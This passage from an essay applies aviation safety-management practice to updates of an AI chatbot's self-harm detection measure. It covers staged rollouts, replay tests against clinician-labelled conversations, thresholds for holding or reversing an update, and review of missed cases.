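Hospitals could use the first method for their own software. The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model came close to this. A hospital could run last year's records through every new version before showing its alerts to doctors. The records would partly reflect how doctors had responded to the old alerts, so the hospital would still need to confirm a good result on the ward.

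Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a fault. Suppose the chatbot's developer gives the weakened self-harm measure to 10% of users for a week. Those users have about 100 risky conversations, and the measure misses 20 instead of five. The update causes 15 extra misses, compared with 150 if everyone had received it. But the developer learns about the fault only if someone looks for the misses.

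Software differs most from aircraft and drugs in how easily a change can be reversed. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old version of GPT-4o, while the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. A hospital might be able to restore an old alert system nearly as fast as OpenAI did, but nobody can recall a dose that a patient has taken. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it.

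Easy reversal also gives a company less reason to look for mistakes promptly, because it can undo them later. Undoing a mistake does not help a user who already needed a crisis message and did not get one.

### The aviation cycle applied to a self-harm measure

An airline following Part 5 begins by describing its system and the hazards. The chatbot's developer would list the model, the filter, the standing instructions, the crisis messages for each country and the people who use the product. The hazard is that someone at risk of suicide sees no crisis message. At launch the measure catches 95% of risky conversations, and the developer decides that it must act if the rate falls to 90%. At that rate the measure would still miss 100 risky conversations a week, so no one should treat the threshold as an acceptable level of harm.

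The owner should be the executive who decides when updates go out, because only that person can hold one back and pay for reviewers. Someone else should run the tests, preferably a person whose bonus does not depend on how many people use the chatbot.

Any change to the model, the filter, the standing instructions or the crisis messages triggers a test. A month without changes also triggers one, because users may start to describe distress in new words. A credible report of a serious miss goes to the owner the same day. Williams and Scurrell likewise recommend escalating findings by severity, so that one severe case can outweigh many mild ones.

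Before each release, the developer replays 1,000 risky conversations, newly drawn from a larger collection that clinicians have labelled. Some should be very long, and some should have signs of distress spread over many messages. If the new version flags fewer than 920, the owner must hold the update. A measure that still catches 95% would almost never score that low by chance, while one that catches 90% would do so about 98% of the time. The weakened version in the example would flag about 800, so the owner would have to hold it.

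The replay might miss the fault, for instance if the collection lacks a new slang term for suicide, so the developer releases the update to 10% of users for a week. This gives it about 100,000 conversations to check. A second, more sensitive program picks out the 1,000 most worrying conversations that the measure did not flag, because misses are so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any. Trained reviewers then read all 1,000, with names and other identifying details removed.

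Suppose this program finds 80% of the misses. Reviewers would see about four misses if the measure works as it did at launch, and about 16 if it has weakened. The developer can set the threshold at ten misses. A measure that still works would reach ten by chance less than 1% of the time, and the weakened one would stay below ten only about 4% of the time. Reviewers should also read the roughly 1,080 flagged conversations to learn whether the number of people in distress has changed. At a minute per conversation, the whole review takes about 35 hours, which even a fairly small company could manage.

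The second program will also miss some cases, possibly the same ones the filter misses. Clinicians should therefore keep adding new conversations to the collection, including some based on complaints from users and their families.

An average can also hide a failure in one group. If teenagers have 100 of the 1,000 risky conversations and the measure catches only 60 of theirs, it can still reach 95% overall by catching 890 of the other 900. For this kind of reason, Williams and Scurrell propose separate baselines for different age groups. To measure the rate for teenagers properly, the developer would need several hundred of their conversations in its collection and a reasonable way to estimate users' ages.

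If reviewers find ten misses, the developer restores the previous version within a day. The owner may overrule this only in writing, giving reasons that the company keeps on record. A product team that uses another company's model may be unable to restore the old version, so it should arrange in advance to keep access to that version. Without access, the team can make the filter more sensitive and accept more false alarms until the developer repairs the fault.

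The developer then reopens its analysis, as an airline must when a control proves ineffective. If the cause was a new slang term, the developer adds the missed conversations to the collection, retrains the filter and warns other companies that use it. The repaired filter has to pass the replay and the week-long trial with 10% of users before everyone receives it.
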